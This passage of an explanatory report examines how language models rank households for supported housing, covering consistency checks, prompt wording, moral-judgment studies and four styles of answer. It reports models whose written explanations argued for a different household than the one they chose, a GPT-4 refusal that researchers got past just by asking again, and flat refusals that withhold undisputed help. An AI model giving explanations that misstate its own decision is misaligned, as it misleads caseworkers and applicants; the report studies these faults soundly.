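Both ranking models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, because the researchers could not send confidential records to an outside company and needed models that would run on their own computers. These models are far weaker than the ones companies sell in late 2026, so the correlations provide little evidence of how a leading model would rank the same files. The correlations are more relevant to an office that uses a small model because it must also keep its records confidential.

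### Two checks on a ranking

Before an office relies on a model's ranking, it can check whether the model's choices are consistent with each other and whether a second run gives the same list. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) explains how to measure both.

Take the five households, A to E, that competed for supported housing. Suppose a model compares them two at a time and picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. It also picks all three of them over D and E, and D over E. The choices among A, B and C form a circular triad, which no ranking can respect in full. The coefficient of consistency is

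ζ = 1 − T / Tmax

T is the number of circular triads and Tmax is the largest possible number. For an odd number of households n, Tmax is n(n² − 1)/24, which is 5 when n is 5. There is one circular triad, so ζ = 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

On a long list, nobody has to look for the triads one by one. If s is the number of comparisons a household wins, then

T = number of groups of three − sum over households of s(s − 1)/2

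Five households make 10 groups of three. A, B and C each win three comparisons, D wins one and E wins none, so the number of circular groups, in which each household beats one of the other two, is T = 10 − (3 + 3 + 3 + 0 + 0) = 1. The resulting consistency score of 0.8 is less impressive than it looks, because deciding each comparison by coin toss would average 0.5 on a list of five, though close to 0 on a list of hundreds.

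The check between runs uses Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

If a model ranks five households A, B, C, D, E in one run and A, C, B, D, E in the next, nine pairs keep their order and one is reversed, so Kendall's tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. With two places to fill, A and B get them after the first run, and A and C get them after the second. Tau can therefore be high even when the change in ranking matters a great deal to two households.

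A ranking can pass one check and fail the other. A program that shuffled the list at random and then answered every comparison from that order would never contradict itself, but it would produce a new list each time. Real models can also do better on one check than the other. Pokharel and colleagues tested Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen models, again with seven or eight billion adjustable numbers, on the St. Louis records and on hospital emergency patients. Llama contradicted itself least on all four sets of data. Qwen gave the steadiest rankings, sometimes by a tiny margin, though it contradicted itself most on three of the four. Contradictory choices can average out into a steady list if there are enough of them.

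The researchers suggest starting with about 30 typical cases and comparing every pair, which takes 435 questions. If ζ is low, the model's choices conflict with each other, and asking about more pairs won't fix the conflicts. If ζ is high but the rankings change between runs, the office should ask about more pairs.

The researchers also found that the models sometimes named one household as their decision and then argued for the other in the explanation, a fault that neither figure reflects. They used another model to work out which answer to count. A caseworker who copied such an explanation into a decision letter would give Omar reasons for a decision the model had not made.

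### A stated definition and a consistent bias

Rankings were much more consistent between runs in the 2026 study than in the previous year's. On the same St. Louis records, Kendall's tau between runs was 0.85 to 0.93. The Llama model whose rankings had barely correlated in the earlier study now scored about 0.88 to 0.92. Tau is usually lower than the earlier study's measure, so the change of measure does not explain the improvement.

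The 2025 prompt asked which household to prioritise without defining priority, while the 2026 prompt defined vulnerability as the likelihood that a household would need homeless services again within two years, even if it got help now. The researchers also refined the prompt over several attempts, asked for a short reason and set the models to vary their answers very little, so the improvement can't be attributed to the definition alone. Still, an office that has a definition of need has good reason to put it in the prompt.

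The researchers' definition is also open to dispute. Suppose two households each have a 90 per cent risk of homelessness without help, and help would cut one's risk to 80 per cent and the other's to 20 per cent. The definition puts the first household ahead because it is more likely to be homeless again after getting help. Few councils would choose that ranking on purpose. But anyone who reads the prompt can see the definition and object to it, which was impossible when the model had to supply its own.

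Neither check can detect a consistent bias, as Pokharel and colleagues point out. A model that always put the younger applicant first, and went by surname when two ages matched, would score a perfect 1 on both. If many towns used it, an older applicant who lost out in one would lose out in the next. Better consistency could make such a bias harder to notice, because staff would never see the odd results that make people suspicious.

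An office can look for a steady bias by ranking last year's applicants under each lawful definition of need and seeing which list the model's ranking most resembles. If the scheme puts the worst off first but the model's list looks most like "expected gain", the office has found the hidden definition behind the model's ranking. It can also copy a file, change one detail such as a name or an age, and check whether the ranking changes.

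### How the wording changes the answer

Researchers send a model thousands of prompts in the same format, but many different people write the files in an aid office. Omar may have written his own letter, while a nurse may have described Ruth in the third person.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested whether such differences affect a model's verdict. They took 2,939 personal disputes from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and gave them to four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Small edits, such as a change to a trivial detail, altered 7.5 per cent of verdicts, which is about as often as the models changed their answers to an identical question. Retelling the same dispute from another point of view altered 24.3 per cent. Changing how the question asked for a verdict mattered even more,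 since two structured formats produced the same verdict only 67.6 per cent of the time.

Vivid writing also affects models' judgments. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models, up to Claude Sonnet 4.5, dilemmas in which a person could break a moral rule to prevent harm. In other versions, they spelled out the benefit, described the suffering in emotional terms, or made the victims members of the person's family. Each change made most models about 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models shifted less than their older ones.

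The 132 people in a companion survey shifted by about as much, between 8 and 12 points. A moving letter probably sways caseworkers too, so this doesn't show that a model is worse than a person. But the model isn't a neutral check on a caseworker, because a well-written file can sway both. An office can reduce the problem by giving the model each applicant's answers to the same questions, in the same order.

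### One answer where people disagree

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Pro which of two patients should get a kidney that either could use. Across 14 dilemmas about age, drinking and family dependants, the minority choice made up 17.3 per cent of people's answers but only 0.2 to 6.2 per cent of the answers from any one model, even though the researchers asked each model all 14 questions 60 times.

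The comparison may seem unfair, since one person who answered the same question 60 times would probably be steady too, but the researchers reply that a single model would be answering many times in place of many people. If a hundred caseworkers disagree about whether Ruth or Omar should come first, some flats will go to people like Ruth and some to people like Omar, but if all hundred use the same model, people like one of them may get every flat.

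The models often settled these dilemmas by a single feature. In one experiment, they judged the same pairs of patients that people had judged in the earlier kidney exchange study. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. Like the DeepSeek models, people generally put age first, but they made exceptions, for example when the younger patient drank heavily and had a history of cancer.

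The researchers also let the models answer "flip a coin". People used that option across the whole range of dilemmas, but the models seldom did. Replacing it with "I need more information" or "Both patients deserve the kidney" made little difference for most models.

Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four open models, continuing their training on 30 decisions from each of 132 people, and tested them on 10 further decisions from each person. The best model, Qwen 3 with 14 billion parameters, predicted 58 per cent of the decisions before fine-tuning and 77 per cent after it. A decision tree, a much simpler kind of program, predicted 78 per cent. An office that only wants to copy a panel's choices therefore gains no accuracy here from a language model, and it can read a small decision tree line by line.

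Fine-tuning also taught the models to answer "flip a coin", but mostly in the wrong cases. More than 60 per cent of their undecided answers came where the person had made a choice, and the models missed more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had been undecided. An office that referred cases to caseworkers whenever the model was undecided would send them many of the wrong ones.

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, found a similar pattern in everyday disputes. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from the same online forum, with 51,776 judgments by its users, and asked ten models for as many judgments on each dilemma as people had given. When nearly all the users agreed, the models agreed with them. When the users were almost evenly split, the GPT models' share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the users' by about 34 percentage points on average.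 For example, a model might call the behaviour acceptable 84 per cent of the time when users were split 50 to 50.

The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. The ten most common values in the models' explanations, led by autonomy, made up 81.6 per cent of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2 per cent for people's top ten. When the researchers added sets of values to the prompt, drawn from those that people mention on each topic, agreement with people improved by 64.3 per cent on their measure. Quarrels between relatives are very different from housing decisions, but a caseworker who reads one fluent explanation after another, all appealing to autonomy, might not notice which considerations were missing.

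A model can give the same answer every time and still reflect people's disagreement, by describing that disagreement in its answer. This is better than varying the answer from run to run. A model that picked Ruth in 60 per cent of runs and Omar in 40 per cent would match a divided panel, but who got the flat would depend on when the caseworker ran it.

Newer models appear to have the knowledge for this. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, tested models on dilemmas for which philosophers had listed what a good analysis should consider. Lists written by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points, but the same models covered only 68 to 72 per cent when they discussed the dilemmas. Four small models covered 81 to 86 per cent in their lists and less than 60 per cent in discussion. The comparison probably overstates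 the lists' advantage, since a model judged the matches and a long list has more chances to match. Even so, a caseworker who asks for all the considerations will probably see more of them than one who asks for an opinion.

### Four answers to "Who should get the flat?"

A developer or an office can train or instruct a model to answer the caseworker's question in one of at least four ways.

| Answer | What the caseworker might read |
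|---|---|
| Verdict | "Ruth should get the flat, because she needs the most help now." |
| Refusal | "I can't help decide who gets housing." |
| Neutral list | "There are good reasons on both sides. Ruth is worse off. Omar could regain his independence." |
| Conditional answer | "If your scheme puts the worst off first, Ruth comes first. If it goes by who would gain most, Omar does, but the forecast of his recovery is four months old. Your allocation policy should say which applies, and I don't have it. Can you paste it in? If it doesn't settle this, the choice belongs to whoever sets the policy." |

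The verdict is the quickest answer to use, but it also hides the most. It is the right answer if the law or the town's policy has already settled the matter and the model has the text. Once the caseworker pastes in a policy that puts severity first, the model should reply that Ruth comes first under that policy and quote the line. Discussing the disagreement further would invite the caseworker to reopen a question that the council has closed.

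A model that refuses to say who needs help most avoids imposing a definition of need, but it also withholds help that nobody disputes, such as pointing out that Omar's form has a blank answer about washing. The refusal may not last, either. The St. Louis researchers got past GPT-4's refusal just by asking again, and a caseworker in a hurry could get a verdict the same way.

The neutral list shows the disagreement, but it may include reasons that the law excludes, and it leaves the caseworker to choose the definition of need.

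The conditional answer ties each result to a definition and leaves the choice of definition to the people with authority over it, but a busy reader may stop at the first name. The model may also misstate the policy, so the office should supply the text and have the model quote it. Somebody has to decide which definitions the answer includes, and the lawful ones on the town's published list are the natural choice. Even a careful answer can influence the reader. Participants in Kube and colleagues' study became more outcome-first after seeing forecasts, so a sentence about Omar's recovery might have the same effect. The office could reduce this influence by always putting the definition in its own policy first.

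OpenAI's Model Spec contains rules that bear on the choice. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a formal framework for how the company's models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules in the February 2025 version, which OpenAI has since updated. They include "Assume an objective point of view", "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", and a rule that no topic is off limits within the framework's bounds. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, the same version bars models from steering users by stressing some important viewpoints and leaving out others.

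The bare verdict fits these rules poorly because it omits the case for Omar and the assumption that severity comes first. A flat refusal is hard to reconcile with the rule that no topic is off limits. The neutral list satisfies the rule on viewpoints but omits the one question that matters, which is what the town's policy requires. The conditional answer fits best because it states its assumptions and includes a request for the missing text.

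Maginative also reports that developers may adjust the style of OpenAI's models and specialise them, but may not present a model as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. A housing software company could probably instruct a model to rank by expected gain if it told the town. If it hid the instruction and sold the product as impartial, it would seem to break the rule. Such rules state what a company intends, so the town would still need to test the model on its own cases.

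### What caseworkers want from these tools

Many caseworkers would rather have help with paperwork than with ranking clients by need. *Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025), a design study with social service staff, describes people short of time and overwhelmed by administrative work. It suggests that AI could format case notes, draft treatment plans and write progress reports, which would give staff more time with clients.

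*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), co-written by child welfare practitioners, found language models useful for picking out important signals in long case records and following how a case had developed, especially compared with risk models that produce a single score. But it concluded that models on their own do not reproduce how caseworkers decide, which involves going back over the evidence, discussing it with others and following set procedures. It also warns that restrictive contracts with suppliers can stop staff from finding out about the model, and that staff may come to rely on it too much.

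Language models have done well on questions whose answers are in a manual. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a chatbot that helps American caseworkers with the rules of programmes such as Medicaid. In a randomised trial and a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, it raised caseworkers' accuracy by 40 per cent on average, with the largest gains in the hardest cases. Caseworkers tended to use it less over time, and the evaluation concluded that offices had to keep supporting staff for the tool to last.

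Ruth and Omar's caseworker could get similar help by asking narrower questions. She could ask who has priority for adapted flats under the council's policy, then check the answer against the policy itself. She could also ask which facts the policy requires and which are missing from the two files, and that might lead her to phone Omar about washing. If the policy doesn't cover severity and gain, she should take that gap to the council, because if a chatbot filled it, the next applicant wouldn't know that anyone had made a choice.
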